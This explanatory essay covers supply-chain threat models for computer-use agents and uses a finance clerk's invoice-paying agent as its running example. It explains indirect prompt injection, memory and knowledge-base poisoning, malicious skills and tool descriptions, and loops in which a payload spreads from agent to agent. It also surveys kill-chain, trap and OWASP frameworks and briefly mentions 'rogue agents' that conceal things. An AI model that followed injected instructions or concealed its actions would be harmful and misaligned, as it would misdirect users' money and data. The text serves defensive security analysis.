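# Supply-chain threat models for computer-use agents

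## What computer-use agents read and why it can redirect them

A computer-use agent is an AI system that carries out tasks on a computer for a person by clicking and typing on the screen, working in a browser or running commands. A user might ask one to fill in an expenses form, book a train or fix a bug, and the agent does this using the user's files, accounts and logins. As it works, it reads a lot of material that neither the user nor the agent's maker wrote, such as web pages, emails, documents and the output of other programs. An attacker who can change some of that material may get the agent to act for the attacker, with the same access.

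Anthropic's *Computer use tool*, the documentation for developers who build on its Claude models, uses "computer use" in a narrow sense, in which Claude receives screenshots of a desktop and replies with mouse and keyboard actions. Other writers also include coding agents, which work mainly through commands and files on a programmer's machine. *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents*, a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, treats browsing agents and coding agents as separate types and notes that "AI agent" has no settled definition. The wider sense is more useful for security because products now combine these abilities. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, can also operate the user's real desktop, and Anthropic warns that this happens outside the sandbox, the confined area in which the agent's commands can run.

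### A finance clerk's agent

Suppose a clerk in the finance department of a small manufacturer has an agent on her laptop, and each week she asks it to deal with the invoices that are due. The agent opens the invoices in her email, checks details on suppliers' websites, updates a spreadsheet of what the company owes and prepares the payments, which she approves in a batch on Friday afternoon. Its memory holds notes on each supplier that carry over from one week to the next.

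The agent has two add-ons. The clerk installed a skill for the spreadsheet work, and the agent reaches the company's accounting software through an MCP server. A skill is a bundle of written instructions, often with scripts, for a particular kind of task. An MCP server is a program that offers tools to an agent through the Model Context Protocol, an open standard for connecting agents to outside data and software. Each tool comes with a written description, which the model relies on to decide when and how to use the tool.

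An attacker would mostly want money from this agent. The company already expects to pay its suppliers, so changing one account number can divert a payment while the batch still looks normal. The mailbox and supplier list are useful for later fraud, saved logins give access to other systems, and a false note in the agent's memory could misdirect payments for months. None of this requires the clerk's password, since the agent already works under her login.

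### The working loop

A language model by itself only turns text and images into text. The harness, which is the software around the model, opens emails and fills in forms by running the model's tool calls. It also assembles the model's input and applies permissions. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) explains how the model and harness work together in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent.

The harness first assembles the context, which is everything the model receives at one step. In Codex this includes the maker's instructions, the definitions of all available tools, a message about permissions, the user's standing instructions (which the harness gathers from several sources), a note of the current folder and finally the user's request. The model then outputs either a message for the user or a tool call, such as a command to run. The harness runs any tool call, appends the result to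 the context and sends the full context back to the model. This repeats until the model outputs a message for the user, which can take hundreds of tool calls for a single request.

Anthropic describes the same loop for an agent that works through the screen, but the result of an action is often a picture. The harness performs the click, takes a screenshot and returns it to the model. Words inside an image on the screen therefore reach the model just as words in an email do.

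In the clerk's case, the first context holds her request, the maker's rules, the tool descriptions from the MCP server and perhaps the supplier notes. When the model opens the inbox, the harness adds the list of messages, and when it opens an invoice, the harness adds its text. By the time the model proposes a payment, a document written by someone outside the company is in the same input as the clerk's request.

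Text the agent reads also stays in its context. Bolin points out that in Codex, each new prompt in a conversation begins with an exact copy of the previous one, including earlier messages and tool calls. When the conversation grows too long, the harness replaces it with a shorter version meant to preserve what has happened so far. A sentence the agent read in the morning can therefore still affect a payment it prepares that afternoon, after the clerk has closed the invoice containing it.

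Bolin also explains that the Codex sandbox covers only the command tool that Codex itself provides, so tools from MCP servers have to enforce their own limits. An MCP server can also change its list of tools in the middle of a session, so the tools it offers now may differ from those it offered when the clerk connected it. According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude can return several actions in one reply, such as a click, some typing and a screenshot, and together these can complete a multistep operation. Anthropic therefore advises developers who ask a human to confirm consequential actions to run that check before each action rather than once per reply.

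### Orders and information in the same input

In *Not what you've signed up for* (2023), Greshake, Endres and colleagues introduced the idea of indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker who cannot access a model directly places text where an application is likely to retrieve it, so that the model follows the text as instructions. They demonstrated the attack on Microsoft's Bing Chat, code-completion tools and their own test applications, and compared processing untrusted text to running arbitrary code.

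Programmers have faced a similar problem with SQL injection, in which an attacker types a database command into a web form that expects a name, and the database runs it. They can prevent this with parameterised queries, which guarantee that the database will never interpret the contents of the form as a command. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C argues that no equivalent guarantee exists for language models. A database engine handles commands and stored values differently, whereas a language model only predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) from all the tokens so far, whoever wrote them.

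A model can mistake text it reads for instructions even without an attacker. *Can LLMs Separate Instructions From Data?* (Zverev, Abdelnabi and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a simulated email program built on Microsoft's Phi-3 model. The model was instructed to summarise the user's emails and never to act on requests inside them. An ordinary email about a team event asked the recipient to send a confirmation, and the model called the function that sends email.

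Zverev and colleagues also proposed a way to measure the problem. Each item in their test has a task, some data and a probe, which is a small unrelated question with a predictable answer. For instance, the task may be to judge the sentiment of a product review, and the probe may ask for the name of a group of crows. The word "murder" in the output then shows that the model answered the probe instead of treating it as part of the review. The researchers put the probe among the instructions in one run and in the data in another, and compute:

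separation score = (probes answered among the instructions but not in the data) ÷ (all probes answered among the instructions)

Suppose a model answers 80 probes when they appear among the instructions, and still answers 60 of those when they appear in the data. Its score is 20/80, or 0.25, where perfect separation would give 1. Dividing by the number of probes the model could answer keeps a weak model from looking safe merely because it can't answer many of them. Every model tested on the dataset of 9,160 items fell well short of high separation, and prompt changes or further training either helped little or made the models less useful. The models are old now, and the test covers a single exchange rather than a long loop of tool calls, but it isolates the property that indirect prompt injection exploits.

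### What training adds

Developers have responded by training models to rank their sources by authority. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which describes how the company's models should behave, gives the most authority to instructions from OpenAI, then developers, then users. It gives none to tool outputs, quoted text or images unless a higher-ranking instruction delegates authority to them. OpenAI said in the document that its production models did not yet fully follow it.

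Training a model to rank instructions by how much it should trust their source is difficult. *IH-Challenge* (Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues, OpenAI, 2026) gives several reasons: a model may fail a test because the instruction was too complicated rather than because it misjudged the source, real conflicts between instructions can be subtle, and models can learn to score well by refusing too much. The paper therefore uses very simple conflicts that a short program can grade. For example, a trusted message might require a yes or no, while a less trusted one tries to elicit something else. OpenAI's *Improving instruction hierarchy in frontier LLMs* (2026) reports that training on these tasks raised GPT-5 Mini's score on conflicts between developer and user from 0.83 to 0.95 and improved its resistance to injected text in tool outputs. Its score on conflicts between system and developer messages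 stayed at 0.86, and it did slightly worse in general chat comparisons. These are OpenAI's own measurements, on a small model that its newer ones have since surpassed. They suggest that the ranking is a learned habit that training can strengthen, rather than a rule the system enforces.

Why the habit fails is less settled, but studies of models' internal activations now offer some evidence. Providers mark each stretch of the context with a role tag that records its source, such as the user, a tool or the model's own reasoning. In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) wrapped identical passages of web text in different tags and trained a simple classifier to recover the tag from the model's activations. Since the passages were identical, the classifier could only learn the effect of the tags. They then applied it to a conversation about gardening with gpt-oss-20b,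 an open model from OpenAI. Even when they tagged the entire conversation as user text, the classifier assigned passages in the style of the model's reasoning an 85% probability of being reasoning and only 2% of being user text. The pattern was similar for text in the style of a user under a tool tag, as when a stranger's invoice reads like a request from the clerk. The degree of confusion also predicted whether attacks worked, with success rising from 2% of attempts at the lowest levels of confusion to 70% at the highest. The method requires access to a model's internals, so it bears less directly on closed commercial systems.

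A different design might do better. *ASIDE* (2025) explores building the separation of instructions and data into the model's architecture, and evaluates this approach with Zverev and colleagues' test. David C, however, thinks prompt injection may never be fully fixed the way SQL injection was. This disagreement matters little to someone assessing an agent today. Anthropic's documentation, whose examples use Claude Opus 5.5, still warns that Claude will sometimes follow commands in web pages or images over the user's instructions, even though Anthropic trains Claude to resist such commands and uses classifiers to scan screenshots for them.

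Even perfect separation of instructions from data would not fully protect the clerk. Her task requires the agent to take the amount and account number from the invoice. A forged account number is false information, so the agent could pay the wrong account without obeying a stranger's instructions.

### Confused deputies and threat models

Security engineers have long used the term "confused deputy" for a program with legitimate authority that is tricked into using it for someone who lacks it. A computer-use agent can become one when a fraudster who has no access to a company's accounting software writes to an agent that does. David C notes that engineers can usually fix a classical confused deputy, but he calls language models "inherently confusable", so designers have to limit the damage instead.

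The purpose of a threat model is to work out what that damage could be. It is a structured account of what needs protecting, who might attack it, what they can do, how the attack would proceed and what harm would follow. A first version for the clerk's agent might look like this.

| Part | Question | The clerk's agent |
|---|---|---|
| Assets | What needs protecting? | Company money, the mailbox, saved logins, supplier records |
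| Adversary | Who might attack? | A fraudster posing as a supplier; someone who controls an add-on |
| Capabilities | What can they change? | Emails they send, websites they run, software they publish; not the laptop or the model |
| Routes | How does that lead to an action? | Invoice text enters the context, the model proposes a different payee, the harness fills in the form |
| Harms | What follows? | A payment to the wrong account, leaked emails, a false supplier note that persists |

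The capabilities row needs the most care, because an attacker who already controls the laptop doesn't need to trick the agent, while one who can only send email has to rely on the agent reading it. *SoK* (Dehghantanha and Homayoun, 2026), a survey of the attack surface of AI agents, distinguishes five kinds of adversary, including people who supply malicious content, people who tamper with components, and people who take over a service that the agent relies on. The last kind is easy to forget. If a fraudster breaks into a real supplier's email account, the false invoice comes from the right address and passes a check on the sender. The survey also separates goals that bring the attacker a direct gain, such as fraud or data theft, from those that mainly prepare for something else, such as planting a false memory. It makes the cautious assumption that a model may follow any malicious instruction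 that reaches it, and that operators should expect this.

Researchers usually report an attack success rate, the share of attempts in a test that reach a stated attacker goal. The rate depends heavily on how that goal is defined. When Ye and colleagues tested whether a web page could make an agent leak a file of secrets, they counted a success only if the agent uploaded the file to a remote server. The same runs of the clerk's agent would give three different rates depending on whether the test counted every run in which the model proposes the fraudster's account number, only those in which the harness enters it, or only those in which the clerk approves the payment.

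### How ordinary software supply chains work

Attackers can reach the clerk's agent through software that she installs, among other routes, and companies have established practices for checking such software. Most programs depend on code that other people wrote. Developers list these dependencies in a file, usually with version numbers, and a package manager downloads them along with their own dependencies. A software bill of materials lists all of a program's components, so that when someone discovers a flaw in one, a company can find out which of its programs contain it. Publishers can sign their packages cryptographically, which lets the installer verify who released a file and whether anyone has altered it since. Before installation, a company can scan a package for known vulnerabilities and malware, or restrict staff to an approved list. None of these practices proves that a package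 is harmless, since an attacker who takes over a publisher's account may be able to sign malicious code. But defenders do have an identifiable package to examine before it runs.

The spreadsheet skill and the MCP server fit this pattern at least in part, but an invoice does not. No developer declared it as a dependency, no bill of materials lists it, and it reaches the agent after all the installation checks are over. Because it can still change what the agent does, some researchers have begun to treat everything an agent reads while working as part of its supply chain.

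## The agentic supply chain as a threat model

Jiang, Yang and colleagues (2026) present a threat model in *Agentic AI as a Cybersecurity Attack Surface*. They treat anything an agent takes in while working that affects what it does as a runtime dependency, and they sort these dependencies into two groups. The data supply chain consists of the sources of information the agent reads, including its stored memory. The tool supply chain consists of the sources of the capabilities it finds, loads and runs.

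The framework's running example is an agent that books a trip to a conference in Berlin. It searches the web for hotels and reads a blog post claiming that one hotel offers a corporate discount through an online service. It then downloads and runs a Python library that the post suggests for accessing that service. Nobody had vetted the post or the library when the agent went into use. The example shows why the framework covers both supply chains, since the agent chose which tool to run based on a piece of data.

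The framework organises other researchers' results, and Jiang and colleagues ran no experiments. They posted the paper in February 2026 and reissued it as *SOK: A Taxonomy of Attack Vectors and Defense Strategies for Agentic Supply Chain Runtime*, with Shiqi Yang instead of Xiaochong Jiang as first author. It is a workshop-level survey, listed online under the second title for ICLR 2026, a machine-learning conference. Its equations label the parts of an attack and are not used to derive results. By comparison, Kim, Guo and Song (2026) published their survey, *SoK: Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI Systems*, at USENIX Security, a leading peer-reviewed security conference. The reason to use Jiang and colleagues' framework is that its categories may help someone find threats they would otherwise miss.

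### Static and runtime supply chains

Resolving a dependency means determining which specific file, program or text will meet a need. Jiang and colleagues compare ordinary software with agents on five points, including when each resolves its dependencies. The last column applies their comparison to the finance clerk.

| Feature | Ordinary software | Agents | The clerk's agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time of resolution | When developers build or deploy the program | While the agent works | It learns which supplier websites to open by reading the invoices |
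| Kind of dependency | Libraries and compiled programs | Context, online services and tools | Invoices, supplier notes, the spreadsheet skill |
| Shape of the graph | One-way, with no loops | Loops | A note it saves this week is something it reads next week |
| Attack surface | Flaws in code | The meaning of what the agent reads | An invoice that reads like a request from the clerk |
| Upstream source | A verified vendor | Whatever supplies information at the time | Anyone who can email the clerk |

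The time of resolution matters most because it determines what a company can check in advance. Once developers fix a library's version, the package manager fetches the same file every time. An agent instead picks what seems relevant to its task, which Jiang and colleagues call "stochastic dependency resolution". Barclay (2026), in *Your Agent's Hidden Supply Chain*, an article for the security company Origin, gives the example of Claude Code, which, when it needs its stored memory files, asks a model to choose up to five that will be useful for the user's current message. Barclay points out that two employees can make the same request and get different behaviour because their laptops hold different notes and add-ons.

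Jiang and colleagues conclude that nobody can list an agent's dependencies in full. Some dependencies are easier to list than others, though. *AgentFlow* (2026) describes a method that analyses the source code of agent programs to help produce a bill of materials for them. The clerk's company could list the spreadsheet skill, the MCP server and the mailbox. It can't list next week's invoices, so its threat model has to describe the mailbox as a channel, including who can put things into it.

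The "verified vendor" entry overstates how far ordinary software can be trusted. *Formal Analysis and Supply Chain Security for Agentic AI Skills* (2026) cites earlier research covering 339 malicious packages in npm, PyPI and RubyGems, the public registries for JavaScript, Python and Ruby code. Developers who install from such registries often depend on strangers too, though they can at least scan a package before it runs.

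### The Man-in-the-Environment adversary

The attacker in this framework, called the Man-in-the-Environment adversary, changes what the agent finds in its surroundings. Jiang and colleagues assume the attacker can't alter the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training), the system prompt (the standing instructions from whoever built the agent) or the computers that host the system. The attacker can plant content in sources the agent is likely to consult, such as wikis, forums and code repositories, and publish deceptive tools in the registries where agents look for them. The planted content and tools have no effect until an agent retrieves them.

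The name is a play on the man-in-the-middle attack, in which someone intercepts messages between two parties and changes them on the way. Encryption is a good defence against that, because if the clerk's agent opens a supplier's website over an encrypted connection, it can be fairly sure that nobody altered the page in transit. But encryption doesn't help when the fraudster runs the website or has broken into it, because the page was false before it was sent. Jiang and colleagues call such an attacker a "runtime supplier", someone who provides the agent with bad material much as a dishonest vendor would.

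Jiang and colleagues attribute the attack to the model's failure to keep instructions and data apart, which they call "prompt–data isomorphism". This explanation is too narrow for the clerk's case because it doesn't cover the forged account number. Elsewhere in the paper, they describe the adversary as corrupting the agent's "ground truth". That description does cover false facts, so it is better for applying the framework to payments.

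A threat model that uses the term "agentic supply chain" should state whether the attacker can write to the computer. Barclay applies the term to an attacker who already has access to the computer and adds a skill and a line of instructions to the agent's files, so that the agent works for the attacker. This attacker leaves the model's weights and hosting alone, but Jiang and colleagues' own examples all involve outside sources and tool registries. The difference changes which defences a company needs, because an attacker with access to the computer does not need the agent.

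Jiang and colleagues list three kinds of harm. The agent may drift from the user's goal without triggering any safeguard, leak confidential information, or put malicious content back into its environment, where agents can read it again.

### The data side: how long an attack lasts

Jiang and colleagues divide attacks on the data supply chain by whether they outlast the session. Within-session attacks work through the context and usually end when the user starts a new session. Most are indirect prompt injections, which can arrive in images and audio as well as text. The paper also includes attacks that exploit in-context learning, a model's tendency to pick up patterns from examples in its input. In many-shot jailbreaking, the attacker fills the context with hundreds of invented dialogues in which an assistant complies with harmful requests, and the model then complies too.

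That last attack fits the framework awkwardly. *Abusing Images and Sounds for Indirect Instruction Injection in Multi-Modal LLMs* (Bagdasaryan, Hsieh and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes jailbreaking, where the user is normally the attacker, from indirect injection, where the user is the victim. The clerk has no reason to jailbreak her own agent, so many-shot examples would matter to her only if someone else supplied them, say in a long document attached to an invoice.

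Bagdasaryan and colleagues' study also shows why a threat model shouldn't take its numbers from the framework paper. Jiang and colleagues credit the study with a 98% success rate, but it gives no success rate. It presents proof-of-concept examples against two open models, LLaVA and PandaGPT. The researchers assumed that the attacker had full access to the model's internals, and they did not try to make the image changes hard to notice. They showed that an altered image can steer a model, which is a much weaker finding than near-certain success against a current product.

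Across-session attacks work through stored information, so a single success can affect many later tasks. Jiang and colleagues split them into attacks that contaminate a knowledge base, a collection of documents the agent searches, and attacks that poison the long-term memory the agent writes for itself.

Zou, Geng and colleagues (2024), in *PoisonedRAG*, studied the first kind in systems that answer questions by retrieving the most relevant texts from a database and giving them to a model. They derived two conditions for a planted text. The system must retrieve it for the attacker's target question, and the model must give the attacker's chosen answer after reading it. With five planted texts per question in a database of about 2.7 million, they got the false answer for 97% of target questions on one dataset. Jiang and colleagues instead report 70% success from poisoning 0.1% of the texts,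 a weaker result from a far larger share, since five texts in 2.7 million is about 0.0002%. The original figures suggest that a database's size gives little protection if the attacker knows what people will ask. But they come from question answering rather than payments, and from models that are now old.

*MemoryDojo* (2026), a benchmark for memory poisoning, sets out the second kind more exactly than the framework does. The agent works through a series of sessions, each with one task. When session t ends, the system updates its memory:

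memory after session t = U(memory after session t − 1, record of session t)

U stands for whatever the system does when it saves, such as extracting facts or merging notes. Before each session, a retrieval step uses the user's new request to retrieve whatever seems relevant from the memory left by the last session. The attacker changes one tool result in one session. They can't change the system prompt, the user's requests, the memory software or any later tool results. The altered result becomes part of that session's record, U may save it, and a later session may retrieve it.

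In the clerk's case, a fraudster might use an invoice to claim that a supplier has changed banks. The agent saves this as a supplier note, which persists across sessions, and retrieves it the following week when that supplier's next invoice arrives. The attack succeeds only if the agent keeps the false detail when it saves the note, retrieves it for the later request, and acts on it.

The division describes how an agent stores information, but it doesn't reliably show how long a threat remains outside the agent. A malicious invoice that the agent never saves to memory stays in the mailbox, and the agent may open it again later. Clearing the context ends that attack only if someone also deletes the email.

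### The tool side: discovery, implementation and invocation

A bad answer from a chatbot may mislead someone, but a tool call can move money or delete a file directly. Jiang and colleagues divide the tool supply chain into three phases and give each its own notation. The first phase, discovery, turns what the agent wants to do into the identifier of a particular tool:

resolve(intent) → tool identifier

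An attacker here tries to make the agent choose the wrong tool. The agent may invent a plausible package name that doesn't exist, and an attacker who has guessed the name can register a malicious package under it. An attacker can also write a tool's description to match common requests better than the legitimate tool's description does. The paper represents both attacks by adding a disturbance, ε, to the intent, so that the function returns a malicious identifier. This notation is slightly misleading because the agent's intent never changes. The disturbance is in the surrounding descriptions, metadata and retrieved text, so defenders should examine those.

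In the second phase, implementation, the harness fetches the code for the tool:

load(tool identifier) → running code

An agent can choose the correct tool and still run harmful code. The tool may do its advertised job until some trigger activates a hidden function. Or the tool's own code may be harmless, but it may install a malicious package as a dependency. Common package managers can run code during installation, so the damage may occur before the agent uses the tool.

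The third phase, invocation, is the actual use of the tool:

invoke(T, θ, C) → (o, Δ)

T is the tool, θ is its arguments (details the agent fills in, such as a file name or an amount), and C is the setting in which the tool runs, including the logins and resources available to it. Calling the tool returns an output, o, and has side effects, Δ, which are changes to the world. An attacker may want to cause a harmful Δ or expose secrets in C, and can do either even if the tool is genuine.

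Jiang and colleagues describe two kinds of invocation attack. In over-privileged invocation, the agent holds broad permissions and uses them for something the user's request didn't justify, as a confused deputy would. In argument injection, the agent calls the right tool with the right permissions, but the attacker influences the arguments. They compare the second to server-side request forgery, a web attack in which an outsider gets a trusted server to send a request the outsider couldn't send directly. Their summary diagram instead lists sandbox escape and privilege escalation as the invocation attacks, so readers who want to adopt the categories described here should follow the paper's text.

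*AgentFlow* describes a similar life cycle for an agent's components, in which people or organisations publish them and agents may then discover, install, configure and invoke them. Jiang and colleagues' scheme has no separate configuration phase, although configuration often determines what C contains. For example, if the clerk's IT department connected the accounting server with an administrator's login, the department made the most important decision about invocation months before the agent opened an invoice.

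The paper also names four invariants, meaning conditions that must always hold for tool use to be secure. It doesn't define them, but their meaning is fairly clear from the attacks it discusses:

- Identity integrity means that the agent gets the tool it meant to get, from the publisher it expected.
- Semantic binding means that the tool the agent selects does what the task calls for.
- Authority bounding means that the agent uses only the permissions that the task justifies.
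- Implementation integrity means that the code that runs is the genuine code for that tool and does nothing hidden.

Jiang and colleagues say that breaking any one of these four conditions is enough to cause harm, but that doesn't mean keeping all four prevents it. When the clerk's agent sends money to a forged account number, it uses the right tool with unaltered code, and it has permission to pay suppliers. The paper would treat this as a failure of "semantic constraint binding", a term it introduces for argument injection but doesn't define. The fraud most likely to hit the clerk therefore falls under the least developed part of the scheme. Someone modelling her agent could add a more specific condition, such as requiring every account number to match a record the company has confirmed through a separate channel.

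### The Viral Agent Loop

The attacks described so far each harm one agent. Jiang and colleagues use the term "Viral Agent Loop" for cases in which one agent's output becomes another's input. In their formula, agent A reads a payload, P, and uses a tool in a way that leaves a change, Δ, in its surroundings. Agent B later retrieves Δ. The formula also requires Δ to contain P, so agent B receives the same payload. This matters because many agents read each other's output harmlessly, and even a false figure passed from one agent to another may go no further. The attack spreads by itself only if each agent writes the payload where the next one will read it.

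Suppose a clerk and a colleague in purchasing each have an agent. The clerk's agent copies a remark from a malicious invoice into the comments column of the payments spreadsheet. The purchasing agent reads the spreadsheet and adds the remark to the company's supplier records, which the clerk's agent consults the following week. Both agents used ordinary permissions, and the fraudster sent only one email. Jiang and colleagues cite an experiment called Morris II as evidence that such spread is possible. In that experiment, a malicious message made an email agent forward it to others.

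Security teams usually picture a software supply chain as a graph without loops, with arrows running from suppliers to users. They can inspect the components one at a time, each after everything it depends on. If one turns out to be malicious, they can follow the arrows from it to their end to find everything it could have affected. A loop removes both advantages. The clerk's agent depends on the supplier records, and the records depend on the agent, so neither comes first. If the company scans incoming email, the scan will miss the remark the second time because it now comes from the company's own records. Deleting the invoice and clearing the agent's memory won't help for long, since the remark will return from the purchasing agent's records.

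Checks can still work in a loop if they apply to each new version of a component instead of to the component once. In the *MemoryDojo* formula, the memory after the third session depends only on the memory after the second and on what happened in the third, so the dependencies between dated versions all run forward in time. A company that recorded the origin of every saved note and spreadsheet entry could trace the remark back to the invoice. Jiang and colleagues' proposed defences include such tracking. The company would have to keep checking, though, because the agent writes something new every week.

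### The clerk's agent in the framework

Each step of the clerk's weekly task has a place in the scheme.

| Step | Place in the framework | What an attacker might supply |
|---|---|---|
| Opens an invoice | Data, within the session | Wording, an image or a false account number |
| Checks the supplier's website | Data, within the session | A page on a site they run or have broken into |
| Recalls its notes on the supplier | Data, across sessions | A false detail saved from an earlier invoice |
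| Picks the skill or an accounting tool | Tool, discovery | A description that leads it to the wrong tool |
| Loads the skill's scripts | Tool, implementation | An altered script or a malicious package it installs |
| Prepares the payment | Tool, invocation | A false value among the arguments |
| Saves a note or updates the spreadsheet | Side effect that may become later input | Text carried over from the invoice |

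In the payment step, T is the accounting software's payment function, and θ contains the payee, account number and amount. C includes the clerk's login, o is the software's confirmation, and Δ is a new entry in Friday's batch. No money has moved yet. The formula has no term for the clerk's approval, so it is clearer to model her release of the batch as a second invocation, with its own arguments and its own chance of error. For that step, the approval screen needs to show her the account number and let her compare it with the old one.

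The spreadsheet skill belongs in more than one row because the harness loads its scripts as code, while its written instructions enter the context and influence the model as an email would. *AgentFlow* cites research on skills whose malicious behaviour is spread across prompts, code and configuration files. Descriptions from the MCP server also have two roles, since they help the model choose a tool and stay in its context during other tasks. A reviewer who files these add-ons under "tools" and checks only their code will miss the text.

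The scheme also fits less well when the agent works through the screen. Jiang and colleagues had in mind an agent that selects a named tool for each job, such as the Python library for hotel discounts. An agent that fills in a bank's web form uses the same mouse and keyboard tools throughout, so it has little to discover or load. The tool is "click" and the argument is a screen position, and whether the click is harmless or pays a fraudster depends on what the page shows there. For that part of the clerk's task, nearly all the risk lies in the data the agent reads and the arguments it derives from that data.

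## Other ways to structure the same threats

Jiang and colleagues sort threats by where an agent's inputs and tools come from, which helps a company work out whom it depends on. Other researchers and security bodies have organised much the same attacks by how far the attacker got, which helps someone investigating a theft, or by which risk to deal with first, which helps a manager with a small budget. The choice of structure affects which defences people think of.

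### The promptware kill chain

In 2011, the defence company Lockheed Martin described break-ins to computer networks as a "kill chain", a series of steps that an intruder takes on the way to a goal. Defenders can use the chain to look for places to interrupt an attack. Brodt, Feldman and colleagues (2026), in *The Promptware Kill Chain*, apply this idea to attacks that begin with prompt injection. They call the malicious input "promptware" because it can do what malware does, such as steal data or spread to other users, by using the permissions of the application that reads it. Their chain has seven stages:

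1. Initial access: the attacker's instructions enter the model's context, for example through an email or a web page.
2. Privilege escalation: the instructions get the model to do something that its training or its system prompt would normally make it refuse. This is usually called jailbreaking.
3. Reconnaissance: the model follows the instructions to find out which files, tools and accounts it can reach.
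4. Persistence: the instructions outlast the session, either in the agent's memory or in a source it will read again.
5. Command and control: the agent keeps fetching new instructions from a place the attacker controls.
6. Lateral movement: the attack spreads to other agents, users or applications.
7. Actions on objective: the attacker gets what they wanted, such as private data or a payment.

The first version of the paper had five stages, and the current version adds reconnaissance and command and control. In an ordinary break-in, reconnaissance happens before entry. An attacker who plants instructions on a web page may not know which agent will read them, so the instructions can direct the model to do the reconnaissance and choose the next step itself. Attackers can also skip or combine stages. Only command and control needs persistence, because an agent that loses the original instructions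 will stop fetching new ones.

Brodt and colleagues treat an agent's own memory as a stronger form of persistence than a malicious email in an inbox. The email takes effect again only if the agent retrieves it, whereas some chatbots add everything in their saved memory to every conversation. The clerk's agent retrieves only the supplier notes that seem relevant to the current request, so for her threat model, how the agent retrieves its notes matters more than where it keeps them.

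The paper also classifies 36 incidents and studies from February 2023 to January 2026 by the stages they covered. None of the three from 2023 covered four or more stages, compared with seven of the twelve from 2024 and 15 of the 21 since then. No attack covered more than five. These figures add up to 22 attacks with at least four stages, but the abstract gives 21 and the introduction gives 15. The sample consists of prominent cases, most of them demonstrations by researchers, so it is better evidence of what researchers have managed to do than of what criminals are doing. The two stages added later have the least evidence, with reconnaissance appearing in only one of the 36 cases and command and control through prompts in only two.

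A kill chain is most useful for finding gaps in a defence. Brodt and colleagues matched published defences to the stages and found that researchers had concentrated on initial access and privilege escalation. They found three defences each for command and control and for lateral movement, and none for reconnaissance.

In the chain, initial access means getting malicious instructions into the context, so a reviewer who followed the stages strictly would leave out an invoice that merely states a false account number.

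### AI Agent Traps

*AI Agent Traps*, a 2026 paper by Franklin, Tomašev and colleagues at Google DeepMind, sorts malicious content into six classes by the part of the agent it targets. A trap is content in a web page or other digital resource that someone has designed to misdirect or exploit an agent. The paper's attacker is much like the Man-in-the-Environment adversary. The last column of this table applies the six classes to the clerk.

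| Class | Target | Example for the clerk's agent |
|---|---|---|
| Content injection | Perception | A supplier's website contains text that the agent reads but the page doesn't display |
| Semantic manipulation | Reasoning | Authoritative wording on a website makes a dubious supplier seem reliable |
| Cognitive state | Memory and learning | A false detail from an invoice ends up in the supplier notes |
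| Behavioural control | Action | An invoice gets the agent to email the supplier list to a stranger |
| Systemic | The interaction of many agents | A false report that a supplier is failing makes many companies' agents cancel orders at once |
| Human-in-the-loop | The human overseer | A reassuring summary gets the clerk to approve Friday's batch without checking it |

The classes overlap, as the paper acknowledges, because some describe how malicious content reaches the agent and others describe what it makes the agent do. Hidden text on a website that gets the agent to email the supplier list is both content injection and behavioural control. Someone planning tests can split the classes into a list of delivery methods and a list of harmful actions, then pair each method with several actions.

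The kill chain has no stage for semantic manipulation, which covers content that influences the agent's conclusions without giving it a command. The forged account number fits this category only loosely, because the paper's examples mostly involve slanted wording and misleading framing. If the agent saves the number, the attack fits better under cognitive state traps, which include false statements planted in a collection of documents that the agent later treats as fact.

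The evidence for the six classes is uneven. *AI Agent Traps* surveys other researchers' experiments and describes systemic and human-in-the-loop traps as more theoretical than the rest. Franklin made a stronger claim on X, writing that every type of trap has documented proof-of-concept attacks, according to The Decoder's *Google Deepmind study exposes six traps*. The paper is the safer guide. It says that attacks on the human overseer are largely unexplored, and that traps that split an attack into harmless-looking pieces, which several agents then reassemble, are more hypothetical. It also notes that many of the categories lack standard benchmarks, so a company that wants to cover all six will have to write some tests itself.

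### The OWASP Top 10 for agentic applications

OWASP, a non-profit that publishes security guidance for software developers, released its Top 10 for Agentic Applications in December 2025 to help organisations decide which risks to address. *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario) introduces the ten categories and names a real incident for six. Besides attacks, the list includes "rogue agents", which conceal things or pursue their own course. The kill chain and the trap classes leave this risk out because they assume an attacker.

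Supply chains come under the fourth category, ASI04. *OWASP ASI04 Explained*, a guide from the security company Zealynx, says the category covers third-party tools, data sources, connectors and other runtime dependencies that are malicious, compromised or impersonated. It says OWASP's worked case is a September 2025 attack that impersonated an MCP server for the email service Postmark. *OWASP ASI04*, from the security vendor PointGuard AI, gives further examples, including prompt templates with hidden instructions, malicious tool descriptions and services whose names resemble legitimate ones. It also says ASI04 extends the supply-chain entry in OWASP's earlier list for language models to components that an agent loads while it works.

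ASI04 borders on three other categories. The descriptions of ASI01 and ASI02 below follow a summary by Auth0, a company that sells login software.

| Category | What goes wrong | Example for the clerk's agent |
|---|---|---|
| ASI01, Agent Goal Hijack | An attacker gets the agent to change its goal or follow hidden instructions | An invoice gets it to search the mailbox for passwords |
| ASI02, Tool Misuse and Exploitation | The agent uses a legitimate tool in an unsafe or unintended way | It uses the accounting software to export every supplier's records |
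| ASI04, Agentic Supply Chain Vulnerabilities | Something from a third party is malicious, compromised or impersonated | The spreadsheet skill comes from someone posing as its publisher |
| ASI06, Memory and Context Poisoning | Planted material keeps affecting the agent's behaviour | A false supplier note diverts payments for months |

One attack can involve all four categories. For example, a malicious skill could give the agent a new goal, have it save a false note about a supplier, and later cause it to misuse the payment function. A company recording this attack should list every category that applies, because the fix differs for each. If it has to choose one, it can choose ASI04 when a check on the component or its publisher could have stopped the attack. Such a check could have caught the malicious skill, but not a malicious invoice from a stranger.

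### MITRE ATLAS and OpenClaw

MITRE, a US non-profit that runs research centres for the government, maintains ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI systems. ATLAS sorts attacks into tactics and techniques. A tactic is what the attacker is trying to achieve at one step, such as getting login details, and a technique is a way of achieving it. These shared names let two companies tell whether they have seen the same kind of attack. ATLAS also has numbered case studies and links techniques to possible mitigations.

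MITRE (2026) used the catalogue in February to investigate OpenClaw, an open-source agent that can act across a user's systems without continuous supervision. The investigation covered four cases, dated within ten days of each other:

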